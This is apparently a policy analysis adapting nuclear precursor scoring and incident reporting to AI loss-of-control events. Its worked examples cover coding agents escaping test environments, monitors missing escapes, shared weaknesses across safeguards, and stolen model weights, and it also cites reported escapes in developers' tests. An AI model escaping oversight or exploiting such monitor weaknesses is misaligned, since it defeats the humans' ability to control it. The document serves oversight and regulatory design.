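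The paper argues that traditional methods work best when accidents come from broken components, but a system containing AI can be dangerous even if every part does what its designers intended. Carlucci and colleagues also object that an event tree needs an initiating event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

They used public documents to analyze a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. In one STPA scenario, staff shut down an agent too late because the approval process was slow or an alert was stuck in a queue. Their analysis with another method, which examines how normal variations in people's work can combine, suggested that a company's controls could all weaken together. Under pressure to be productive, staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that seem useless and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable by itself,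 but together they act like a common-cause failure, although no single event causes it.

An event tree can represent delays, as the branch about stopping the agent in time does. Gradual weakening is harder to represent, but an analyst could treat it as a degraded condition and raise the failure probability at several branches. That would require measurements, and Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the share of agent activity that the company monitors, the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

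STPA cannot replace the tree in a precursor program because it does not produce a score. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards they found because they had no operating data. They also acknowledge that other analysts might draw the control diagram differently. The STAMP/STPA paper covers only a simple arrangement with human controllers and leaves out interactions among AI agents. It also does not compare its framework with alternatives.

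The two approaches can work together. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) used STPA to study how control might pass between people and AI at a nuclear plant. It identified hazards such as an operator taking over too late, and left probabilistic analysis for a later step, if required. The same order would suit AI loss of control. For the escaped agent, STPA could divide the question of staff response into more useful questions, such as whether the person who gets the alert has the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone else.

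## Scoring AI misbehavior when the probabilities are poorly known

An analyst can score an AI event much as the NRC scores a reactor event, by multiplying the probabilities that the remaining safeguards would have failed. But for AI most of these probabilities are guesses, and one bad guess can change the score a thousandfold.

### One event, three scores

Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and reaches the internet. Four more things would have to go wrong before the escape became an irreversible loss of control. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

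| What would have to go wrong | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses the escape | 0.1 |
| Network controls fail to block the agent | 0.2 |
| Staff fail to shut the agent down | 0.05 |
| Nobody can reverse the result | 0.01 |

If the failures are independent, the chance of all four is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1×10⁻⁵.

This score applies if the monitor caught the agent, because the NRC's approach assumes that a safeguard that worked could have failed. If the monitor missed the agent, the analyst replaces 0.1 with 1, and the score rises to 1×10⁻⁴.

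The other safeguards may share the monitor's weakness. The network controls might use the same language model to decide which traffic is suspicious, and staff are less likely to shut down an agent if no alarm has gone off. Suppose the analyst therefore raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5 (also invented). The score becomes

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 4×10⁻³,

which is 40 times higher. Once the monitor has failed, its usual miss rate no longer matters, so an investigator's time is better spent finding out what else depends on it.

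The same figures can be used to score a nine-day monitor outage in which no agent escaped. Suppose the developer ran 2,000 tests in that time and one test in 20,000 leads to an escape. The expected number of escapes is 0.1, and each would have been more dangerous without the monitor. If the other safeguards are independent of the monitor, the outage added 0.1 × (1×10⁻⁴ − 1×10⁻⁵) = 9×10⁻⁶ to the probability of an irreversible loss of control.

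### The least certain number

Developers can estimate three of the four probabilities with tests and drills, but nobody can test whether a loss of control is irreversible. The table shows the scores for values of that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

| Chance that the result is irreversible (invented) | Monitor worked | Monitor failed | Monitor failed, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
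| 10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻² | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 4×10⁻³ |
| 10⁻¹ | 1×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻³ | 4×10⁻² |

The scores in the "monitor failed" column range from barely a precursor to a significant precursor on the NRC's scale, so an agency that used the NRC's thresholds would be basing its classification of the event on a guess.

Early precursor analysts had a milder form of this problem. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, Minogue (1983) explained that estimates become less reliable further along an event tree because they rest more on extrapolation and less on observation. Minogue, who directed the NRC research office that sponsored the ASP program, considered the program's estimate of core damage frequency its least reliable result.

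An AI analyst can avoid the worst guess by ending the calculation earlier, at the point where the developer fails to stop the agent. The three scores are then 0.001, 0.01 and 0.4, and all of them depend on things developers can test. They measure how close the developer came to losing control, but not how bad the consequences would have been.

### When a ranking holds up

In every row of the table, the second score is 10 times the first and the third is 400 times the first. The uncertain number multiplies all three scores equally, so it cannot change their order. An agency could therefore rank the versions of the event by danger without knowing the actual risk of any of them.

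Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. A 1982 industry review concluded that the first ASP report had overestimated the frequency of core damage by a factor of 30. The reviewers gave operators more credit for coping with failures and assumed that repairs made after past accidents had worked. Minogue accepted that the absolute values were open to serious question, but still considered the top 52 events a "reasonably defensible" selection of the most important ones from 19,400 reports. His judgment did not extend to the exact order of those events, and it came from the program's sponsor.

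Other nuclear rankings have been less stable. The 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse fell well down the NRC's list between 2004 and 2024. In June 1980, the emergency shutdown system at Browns Ferry failed when it was needed. The event scored about 3×10⁻⁴, too low for the list of dominant events, largely because the system had worked recently. Minogue still thought it was an important precursor because of what it revealed about shutdown systems.

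A ranking is less reliable when the uncertain number differs between events. Suppose that a flaw in a developer's security gave somebody a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying a model's weights. If a copied model is as hard to recover from as an escaped agent, this event scores a tenth as high as the escape that the monitor missed. But stolen weights may be much harder to recover from. If the chance of an irreversible result is 0.5 for stolen weights and 0.01 for the agent, the theft risk scores five times higher. (These figures are invented too.)

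Unrelated errors can also reverse a ranking. If each score has a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, and these errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, two events whose scores differ tenfold are in the wrong order about 8 percent of the time. If the scores differ only threefold, the figure is about 25 percent. An agency could reasonably sort events into a few broad groups, but it should give little weight to the difference between the events ranked 14th and 15th.

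A ranking also leaves out whatever the analyst did not model. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a 1990 study of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. About 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the risk from tile failure, and technicians used a map of the critical tiles to decide which to inspect first. But the study generally did not cover the reinforced carbon on the edges of the wings, where debris seems to have first hit the shuttle Columbia before it was lost in 2003.

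### Counting the safeguards left

Another way to rate an event is to count the safeguards that remained. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event was. The scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was a 7 and Three Mile Island a 5.

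An event without actual consequences can be rated Level 3 at most. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) gives the example of a plant where ice blocked the water intake, leaving one reactor without its essential on-site power supplies for about an hour. The event had no actual consequences, but it is rated Level 3 because a loss of offsite power during that hour would have left the reactor without adequate cooling.

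The manual has a separate method for reactors running at power, which considers how likely a disturbance was and how much of each safety function still worked. For reactors that are shut down and for many other nuclear facilities, the procedure is simpler:

1. Decide how bad the accident could have been if every safeguard had failed. This limits how high the rating can go.
2. Count the independent safety layers that were still in place.
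3. Look up the basic rating. If the worst possible accident is Level 5 or higher, more than three remaining layers give Level 0, three give Level 1, two give Level 2, and one or none gives Level 3.
4. Consider adding one level if the event revealed a common-cause failure, poor procedures or a weak safety culture, unless the count already reflects the problem.

A layer should fail only about once in 100 demands. Two pumps count as two layers if either could do the whole job, but as one if both depend on a support system that has no backup. Surveillance counts as a layer only if somebody can act on what it finds.

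To rate the escaped agent, an analyst would have to assume that an irreversible loss of control belongs in the highest class of accident. The rating then depends on what counts as a layer. In the shared-weakness version, the network controls and the shutdown procedure count as one layer in the table.

| Version of the event | Score (invented) | All safeguards count | Outside recovery does not count | Only layers that fail about 1 time in 100 or less count |
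|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor worked | 1×10⁻⁵ | 4 layers, Level 0 | 3 layers, Level 1 | 1 layer, Level 3 |
| Monitor failed | 1×10⁻⁴ | 3 layers, Level 1 | 2 layers, Level 2 | 1 layer, Level 3 |
| Monitor failed, shared weakness | 4×10⁻³ | 2 layers, Level 2 | 1 layer, Level 3 | 1 layer, Level 3 |

The two looser counts rank the versions in the same order as the scores. The strict count follows the manual most closely but gives every version Level 3, because the monitor, the network controls and the shutdown procedure are all too unreliable to count as layers. That may be a fair judgment of AI safeguards, but it would not help an agency decide which escape to study first. An AI scale would need its own definition of a layer, perhaps with weaker safeguards counting as half a layer.

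Counting layers is quick, and people can check the result without a risk model. But it gives the same weight to a safeguard that fails once in 100 demands and one that fails once in 10,000.

The IAEA does not intend INES for rating malicious acts. This matters for AI because an agent that is looking for a way around its safeguards behaves more like an intruder than a broken pump, and may defeat several layers that look independent. The IAEA also advises against using the ratings to compare companies or countries. When the facts are still unclear, it recommends a provisional rating, followed by a final one with an explanation of any change. This practice would suit AI incidents well.

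### Ranges instead of single numbers

An analyst can also keep the probabilities but give each one as a range. For the escape that the monitor missed, suppose the ranges, which are invented, are 0.1 to 0.4 for the network controls, 0.02 to 0.2 for the shutdown and 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ for irreversibility. The product is 2×10⁻⁷ using the low ends and 8×10⁻³ using the high ends.

This range is probably too wide if the errors are unrelated, since the three guesses are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are again bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90 percent range is about 1×10⁻⁶ to 1.6×10⁻³. Nearly 90 percent of the variance comes from the irreversibility guess. But safeguards with a shared weakness could all be at their worst together, so the wider range is safer for AI.

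A range can still be enough to decide whether to investigate. If the whole range is below the agency's threshold, analysts can drop the event, and if it is all above, they should investigate. If the threshold falls inside the range, they can try to narrow the estimate that adds most to its width. When nobody can narrow that estimate, as with irreversibility, someone has to make a judgment and should record it as one.

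### Updating from precursor counts

Bayesian updating starts with an estimate made before seeing the data, called a prior, and adjusts it as data arrive. *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984) splits the probability of a core melt into the probability of a precursor and the probability that the remaining safeguards would then fail. The prior came from the *Reactor Safety Study*. Updating on the observed precursors and the absence of a core melt lowered the estimate by a factor of 2 to 4. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) develops a Bayesian method for estimating the annual frequency of core damage from ASP results.

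The estimate can fall because, as the National Academy of Engineering committee pointed out, a harmless precursor is evidence of safety as well as danger. People can disagree even about how many accidents have happened. Lewis counted no core melts, while the committee describes Three Mile Island as a partial meltdown.

For AI, the frequency of escapes is the easier probability to estimate. A standard formula is

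estimated rate = (α + n) / (β + T),

where n is the number of escapes in T test runs, and the prior has the weight of α earlier escapes in β earlier runs. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses this formula for failures on a power grid, so that a power source with no failures in four years does not get an estimated rate of zero. Suppose that the prior is one escape in 10,000 runs, which is invented. Anthropic's first review found six escapes in 141,006 runs. The updated rate is 7 in 151,006, or about one in 21,600, which is close to what the data alone would give.

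The formula assumes that escapes happen independently and at a constant rate. Anthropic's six escapes had one underlying cause, and if they count as one event, the rate falls to about one in 75,500. A new model could change the rate suddenly, and better monitoring could make escapes seem more common when they are only easier to find. Combining several companies' data also assumes that the companies are alike. The ASP program could pool its data more easily because its main aim was to estimate the risk from all plants together.

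The chance that an escape becomes irreversible is much harder to estimate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a common formula for failure probabilities in safety work, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every probability is equally likely before any trials. For six escapes with no irreversible loss of control, the formula gives 1 in 8. With a prior equivalent to one irreversible loss of control in 10,000 earlier escapes, the same six escapes give about 1 in 10,000, so the choice of prior alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 1,250. With the uniform prior, it would take almost 10,000 escapes without irreversible loss of control to bring the estimate down to 1 in 10,000.

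*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) addresses the same problem for robots, where some major failures have never happened. Experts specify only part of a prior, and the method produces a range instead of a single number. The range shows the uncertainty but cannot replace the missing data.

Data are more useful for individual safeguards, because safeguards fail often enough for the failures to be counted. If a monitor misses 20 of 200 planted attacks, the formula gives 21/202, or about 10 percent, and the prior hardly affects the result. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes a similar case for learning from near misses in road traffic, where the chance of a crash at any moment is so small that even enormous datasets give noisy estimates.

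The choice of precursor also affects the risk estimate. The 1990 shuttle study used poorly bonded tiles as its precursor and put the risk of losing a shuttle because of the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. According to Paté-Cornell, NASA thought this was too high, and a contractor redid the analysis using tiles lost in flight. Only one tile had been lost in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. When two more tiles came off, it went back to about 1 in 1,000. If an AI agency counted only escapes, a few events could change its estimates just as sharply. Degraded barriers are more like weak bonds, since they are more common and people can find them before anything gets out.

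A long run of harmless precursors can also make people too confident. Cameras recorded strikes by loose foam on 65 of 79 shuttle missions, and NASA came to treat them as an acceptable risk. But by the formula above, the chance of disaster on the next strike would still be 1.5 percent after 65 harmless ones, unless engineers had other reasons to think it lower.

### Asking a language model for the probability

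*Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025) describes an attempt to automate precursor-based assessment. One agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o read 90 reports on US chemical accidents and listed the warning signs from roughly the week before each accident. A second agent received background on the plant, then the warning signs one at a time. After each sign, it estimated the probability of a major accident.

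The estimate rose by an average of 8 percentage points per warning sign, but at the fourth the median jumped from 42 to 77 percent. The study calls this a tipping point, though that does not by itself justify a rule that four precursors require action.

The data cannot support such a rule because every case ended in an accident. Chemical plants may often have four warning signs in a week without an accident, and those weeks are not in the sample. If only one such week in 100 ended in an accident (an invented figure), the right estimate would be 1 percent. The researchers also checked the second agent against their own estimates for just ten cases, which they had used to design it. The study therefore measures how alarming a sequence of events looks to a reader.

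The first agent may be more useful. In the ten test cases, it found 84 percent of the warning signs the researchers had identified, and 88 percent of the signs it listed were correct. An agency could use a similar tool to search long reports for earlier faults, if people also checked for what it missed.

### Escalation criteria without probabilities

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose criteria that do not require a score. Their framework, which takes account of regulation as of April 2026, sorts incidents by whether they need an international response. The outcomes are to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it.

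The framework has eight criteria. Two filter out incidents in which AI was not a cause or that fall outside the framework's scope. A third immediately escalates any incident involving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control, even if nobody has been hurt. This criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox. Another groups incidents that share a root cause, so that many small ones can count as a large one. The rest cover the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible harm, and near misses that reveal a flaw affecting other systems or countries.

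Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had occurred, but the incident met the near-miss criterion. Another incident involved many users making sexualized deepfakes with the chatbot Grok. It reached the escalation level only when the images were considered together.

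Ten incidents are too few to estimate an error rate, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. Most of the ten were also prominent cases, so the test reveals little about how many false alarms the criteria would produce among thousands of routine reports.

Under the framework, the escaped agent would probably lead to an alert if staff stopped it but the same flaw could affect other systems. If staff could not stop it, the framework would escalate the incident immediately. These results are sensible and require no probabilities, but all three versions of the worked example would get the same alert, even though one is 400 times as dangerous as another.

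For continuing problems with no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring a rate and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. An AI agency could do the same with monitor outages or escape attempts, once it had enough data to know what rate was normal.

### Choosing the threshold

Paté-Cornell compares choosing an alert threshold to setting a smoke alarm. People switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, and one that is not sensitive enough sounds too late. A good threshold depends on how often the danger arises, how bad it is, how people respond after false alarms, and how much they can do with the warning time.

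Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year and ten describe serious weaknesses. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events flagged | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other events flagged | 99 of 990 | 297 of 990 |
| Total to investigate | 108 | 307 |
| Share of flagged events that are serious | 8 percent | 3 percent |

The lower threshold catches one more serious event but requires 199 more investigations. If each investigation costs $50,000, they cost about $10 million in total. If missing the event leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $10 billion, the expected loss is also $10 million, so the two thresholds are about equally good. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the lower threshold is clearly better. The choice depends on how bad people think a loss of control would be, and lawmakers or the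 agency's leaders should state their assumption openly instead of leaving it to the analysts.

False alarms cost money, and they can also make investigators careless. If investigators with 307 cases overlook two of the ten serious ones, they catch eight, fewer than they would under the higher threshold. Missing a serious case can also damage the public's trust in the agency.

Nobody can estimate the probability of an irreversible loss of control precisely enough to use the NRC's threshold of one in a million. A better starting point would be to score each event by the chance that the developer would have failed to stop the agent. With a threshold of 1 in 100, the agency would investigate the escape that the monitor missed but not the one it caught. The agency could add up the scores of events with the same cause, so that ten small escapes through one flaw would also qualify. It should investigate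 a few kinds of events whatever their score, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or a failed attempt to shut down an agent.

The first threshold will be partly a guess. The agency could estimate how many serious events the threshold misses by fully investigating a random sample of the reports it would have dropped. If 50 such reports include no serious weakness, the share of dropped reports that do is probably below 6 percent. That could still mean dozens of missed events a year, so the agency would need a larger sample or several years of results before raising the threshold.

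## Who receives, checks and acts on the reports, and at what cost

A nuclear event report goes to an agency that can check it and punish the company that sent it. Plants cannot operate without an NRC license, and the agency took 71 enforcement actions of the more serious kinds in 2025, including some against individuals and unlicensed companies, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis. AI developers report to offices with much less capacity to check reports and punish companies. The NRC has also cut its inspections and proposed ending some of the phone reports.

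### From the phone call to the response

When a plant calls, staff at the NRC's operations center enter the report in a database and email the agency's managers and regional office. They normally post it on the public website by the next business day, according to the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024).

The NRC can check a plant's account of an event through its own inspectors. At least two resident inspectors work at every operating plant, and specialists visit from the regional offices. The standard program takes 2,012 hours of inspection a year at a typical two-reactor site, or about one person's working year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The inspectors also deal with problems that never lead to a licensee event report (LER), such as the Waterford generator failure of 2024.

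The analysts who score precursors work in the NRC's research office, while a different office licenses the reactors. This separation is useful because a precursor can expose a mistake in something the licensing staff approved. The separation is only partial, since both offices answer to the same commissioners and the analysts often adopt inspectors' findings. The company that runs the reactor gets 30 days to comment on a draft score before the NRC decides the final one.

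Before the final score is ready, managers use a quick risk estimate to decide how many inspectors to send. If the inspectors conclude that the company's poor performance caused the problem, the color of their finding can move the plant into a category with closer oversight. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the program were in the top category and the other five were in the second, with one or two minor problems to resolve, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A precursor that was not the company's fault does not change the category, but the NRC still reports any score of 10⁻³ or higher to Congress.

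The NRC doesn't always use its authority to the full, as when it let Davis-Besse delay its nozzle inspection.

### The proposal to end some of the calls

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to end all telephone notifications of nonemergency events. The commissioners agreed in 2021 to consider a narrower change, but barred the staff from shifting the work of gathering and passing on the information from the companies to the resident inspectors. The staff also had to drop the idea if the costs outweighed the benefits or if it would leave the NRC knowing too little about what was happening at plants.

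The staff's June 2024 proposal would have removed six criteria from the telephone rule, 10 CFR 50.72, but kept the one for seriously degraded barriers. The staff argued that the six were not important to safety, did not call for prompt NRC action, or covered events that the agency could follow in other ways. The table also shows which of the six events require a written report under the LER rule, 10 CFR 50.73.

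| Event that would no longer require a call | Does the LER rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor coolant system, or should have | Yes |
| A genuine signal starts certain safety systems | Yes |
| A condition could have prevented a safety function | Yes |
| The plant plans a news release or notifies another agency about a safety or environmental matter | No |
| A contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility | No |
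| The plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency or communicate offsite | No |

The proposal would also have let plants submit some of the remaining notifications through an online portal instead of by phone.

The expected savings were small. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* estimated a net benefit of about $3.7 million over the life of the rule at a 7 percent discount rate, with a 90 percent range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million. The NRC would have gained about $2.2 million and the companies about $1.7 million, while state and local governments would have lost about $250,000. The companies' share comes to roughly $18,000 for each of the 95 reactors.

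The estimate includes no cost for finding out about events later, because the NRC concluded that the change would not affect its ability to protect the public. But if a major accident would cost $100 billion (a figure invented for illustration), the savings would disappear once later notice raised the chance of one by more than about 1 in 27,000 over the life of the rule.

One NRC employee formally objected to the proposal, arguing that it would make the agency less open, shift work to the resident inspectors, and leave a gap in the NRC's awareness that only those inspectors could fill. The last two effects would have violated the commissioners' conditions. The employee also thought the proposal did not fully consider new reactor designs.

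Another employee suggested keeping the calls about emergency cooling, safety systems and safety functions but giving plants more than eight hours to make them. The employee also wanted to keep the calls about lost communications, or at least to ask the states, before ending those calls, how that would affect their emergency plans.

The staff acknowledged that NRC headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, but said that normal inspections and licensee event reports (LERs) would keep the agency sufficiently informed. They also said that resident inspectors would not have to collect more than existing procedures required.

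That answer is good enough for precursor analysis, which starts from LERs. It is weaker for an immediate response, because an LER can arrive 60 days after the event, and events under three of the six criteria don't produce one. If managers at headquarters wanted to know about such an event the same day, they would have to hear about it from the resident inspector, whatever the procedures required. Allowing more time for the calls would have eased some of the pressure on the companies and kept the information.

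The proposal never became a rule in that form. By February 2026 the NRC had merged it into a larger package of changes under docket NRC-2025-1138, part of the agency's response to Executive Order 14300. The NRC announced the package in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reproduces the NRC's list of changes, where this part appears only as an update to the requirements for reporting nonemergency events. The list does not name the criteria the NRC would remove, so the six from 2024 indicate what the agency wanted but may not match the new text. The package would also revise the rules for reporting defects and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping.

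PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026) gives November 9 as the deadline for comments. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed the proposal for May and the final rule for November 23. Keeping the November date after missing the May one would have left the NRC two weeks to consider the comments. Lawmakers who want to copy the telephone rule should check which version is in force.

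### Fewer inspections

The staff's 2024 argument relied on inspections, and the NRC has since reduced them. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved changes that, together with earlier ones, cut standard inspection hours by about 38 percent. That would leave roughly 1,250 hours a year at the typical two-reactor site. Morgan Lewis describes the cut as 38 percent of safety inspection resources and 50 percent of those for security, but the NRC includes the security changes in its 38 percent.

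The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) main reason for the changes is that plants have become safer. Since 2000, the number of precursors per year has fallen by about 60 percent and emergency shutdowns have fallen by about half. The average number of inspection findings above Green per year was about 70 percent lower from 2015 to 2024 than from 2000 to 2014. Inspection hours fell by only 7 percent over the whole period. The staff also found that some procedures, including the separate ones for flood protection and heat exchangers, overlapped with others or rarely turned up problems, so they moved the most important parts into other procedures. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program".

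The fall in precursors is evidence that plants have become safer, but it is a questionable reason to inspect less, because about half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from inspection findings. If inspectors have less time and find less, the count may fall even if the plants are no safer, and the NRC could take the lower count as a reason for further cuts. The effect may be modest, since many findings follow failures that the plant's own tests reveal. The ASP program also found no significant trend over that decade, so most of the decline probably came earlier.

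The commissioners went further than the staff on engineering inspections. The staff had proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) made it every three years. A hidden fault that appears at a random time and can be found only by this inspection would last 18 months on average instead of six. ASP scores would not fully show the difference, because they usually count at most one year of exposure.

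In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026), one of the five commissioners, supported the staff's proposal for annual engineering inspections. Marzano pointed out that most findings from these inspections are minor because the inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, not equipment that has failed. Recent inspections had found poor preventive maintenance, inadequate testing and weak control of design changes. The inspectors look for the same kind of condition that the rule on degraded barriers covers, and a measure such as findings per hour can easily undervalue this work.

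Marzano approved most of the other cuts but warned that together they mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies". The cuts also give resident inspectors more work, including parts of the engineering, security and emergency preparedness inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that seven resident inspector offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, although staffing had improved from earlier years.

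The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection of how well each company finds and fixes its own problems. Marzano objected, and the commissioners kept a reduced version, held every three years with two fewer inspectors. This may be the most important inspection for a reporting system, because a company can report only the problems it has noticed.

The commissioners said the staff could restore inspections if safety performance declined significantly. Precursor counts would be slow to reveal such a decline, since they would probably miss a 50 percent rise from one half of a decade to the next. The commissioners also ordered a review, within two years of the final rules, of the combined effect of all the regulatory changes. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter on September 18 questioning whether the NRC had adequately studied that effect. According to the letter,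 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents were under revision.

### Who could receive AI reports

AI has several offices to receive reports but no equivalent of the NRC. A developer that operates in California, New York and the European Union may have to report one incident to three offices with different deadlines and definitions. A common form would save work and make the reports easier to combine. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for one.

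The offices also have different powers. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports, but SB 53 leaves suing for penalties to the state's attorney general. The law gives the office no inspectors and no authority to pause an AI system. The office has experience with urgent calls because it manages responses to earthquakes and wildfires, but it would need to hire or borrow people who understand AI models.

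The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. The European Commission can order corrections and impose fines. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can also evaluate a model and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. These powers are most useful once the Commission knows what to ask about, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic only after their agents had escaped.

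The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ people who can test a monitor by attacking it or study a model's reasoning. But none of the three laws directs reports to them, and they have generally tested models with the developers' cooperation. California could pay an institute or a laboratory to analyze its reports, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays the Idaho National Laboratory to screen licensee event reports.

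### How an agency could check a report

An AI agency would first have to find out whether developers were reporting everything they should. Randomly sampling logs would not work well for rare events. At the rate of incidents in Anthropic's first review, an inspector would need to sample about 70,000 test runs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one incident. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have revealed the problem much faster.

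Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on the barriers. They could try to connect to the internet from a closed test environment, plant examples of misbehavior to see whether the monitor catches them, and ask staff, without warning, to stop an agent. They could also compare the number of sessions in the computing records with the number the monitor processed, which would show whether the monitor had been off. They would need to see internal systems for this, but would not need a copy of the model's weights.

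After a serious report, investigators would need the agents' logs and the safeguard settings at the time. They would also need to interview the staff who saw the first signs and rerun the same version of the model on the developer's machines.

Sidhu and colleagues note that investigators also need a record of the organization's decisions, such as changes to the design after release and who approved them. An agency could easily overlook these records because they are not in the logs. In the OpenAI incident, for example, it mattered who had known about the early warnings.

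Companies other than the developer will hold some of the evidence. Signs of one incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of apps that use the model, so that no single company sees them all. An agency that could inspect only the developer would miss some of these signs, so its powers should extend to at least the cloud providers.

People will also notice things that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of them. The study covered various service failures, so the share could be quite different for misbehaving agents. It still supports giving employees and users a way to report directly to the agency. SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers.

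Resident inspectors would probably help at the largest developers. They could ask about an odd alert the same afternoon, whereas an inspector who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. Placing two at each of ten developers would take only 20 people. It would be harder to recruit inspectors with the right skills, because developers want to hire the same people, and to keep them from becoming too close to the staff they inspect.

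### Who should score the events

The analysts should not work for anyone who approved the safeguards or promotes the industry. An AI institute might suit the role because it has the expertise and does not license anyone. An institute that tests models can also be involved in the incidents, as AISI was in 2026, so it would need an outside reviewer for those cases.

Developers should see draft scores, as nuclear companies do, because they know their systems best and can correct factual errors. The agency should publish the developers' comments and its reply. But it needs to keep the final decision, as the NRC did at Sequoyah, where it still counted the generator failure as a precursor after the company was cleared of poor performance.

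There is currently very little consistent data to analyze. Sidhu and colleagues find that organizations define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents differently, which limits how deep, representative and accurate any analysis can be. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, uses several classification systems, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. There is no agreement on when an incident begins and ends, or whether the same failure in many copies of a model counts once or many times. The number of escapes in Anthropic's tests could be six or one, depending on the counting rule.

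An agency needs a small permanent staff, not just more reports, to classify every report by the same rules and reclassify old ones when the rules change. The NRC has not always reclassified old reports, which is one reason its early precursor counts are hard to compare with recent ones. The categories will also need to change. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would put most current incidents under "other".

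### What should happen after a score

An agency will find it easier to act if it has decided beforehand how it will respond to each score. The following illustrative scheme is based on the chance that the developer would have failed to stop the AI system.

| Chance that the developer would have failed to stop the system | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | The agency files the report and adds the score to others with the same cause |
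| From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Inspectors visit within a week and test the barrier themselves |
| 1 in 10 or higher | Independent investigators take the case, the developer pauses the affected work until the barrier passes a test, and the agency notifies lawmakers |

In the invented example of the escaped agent, the agency would put the report on file if the monitor had caught the agent (1 in 1,000), send inspectors if the monitor had missed it (1 in 100), and require a pause if the other safeguards shared the monitor's weakness (4 in 10).

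The first visit would have to rely on a rough score, as the NRC's does. The agency should also act when nobody was to blame. The NRC ties closer oversight to poor performance, which is fair to companies but can leave a serious precursor without a set response. For AI, a weakness shared by several companies' monitors might be nobody's fault but still be the most urgent problem to fix.

Requiring a pause is the hardest part. The NRC can order a plant to shut down because it controls the license, but these AI laws do not require a license to train a model or use it internally. California would need a new law to require a pause. The EU could perhaps use its power to order corrections, if the AI Act turns out to cover tests.

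### What to publish

A company may report less if every report becomes public. AI reports can also contain details of unpatched software flaws, users' private conversations and trade secrets. Removing names from the logs may not be enough to protect users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in anonymized data. These are good reasons to keep some material confidential, and California's law protects all of it.

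But secrecy also keeps other developers from checking their own systems for flaws reported elsewhere, and keeps outsiders from telling whether the agency is doing its job. For years the NRC has published event reports within about a day, and plants still file them, although the threat of enforcement surely helps. A weak AI agency might have to offer more confidentiality at first to get any reports.

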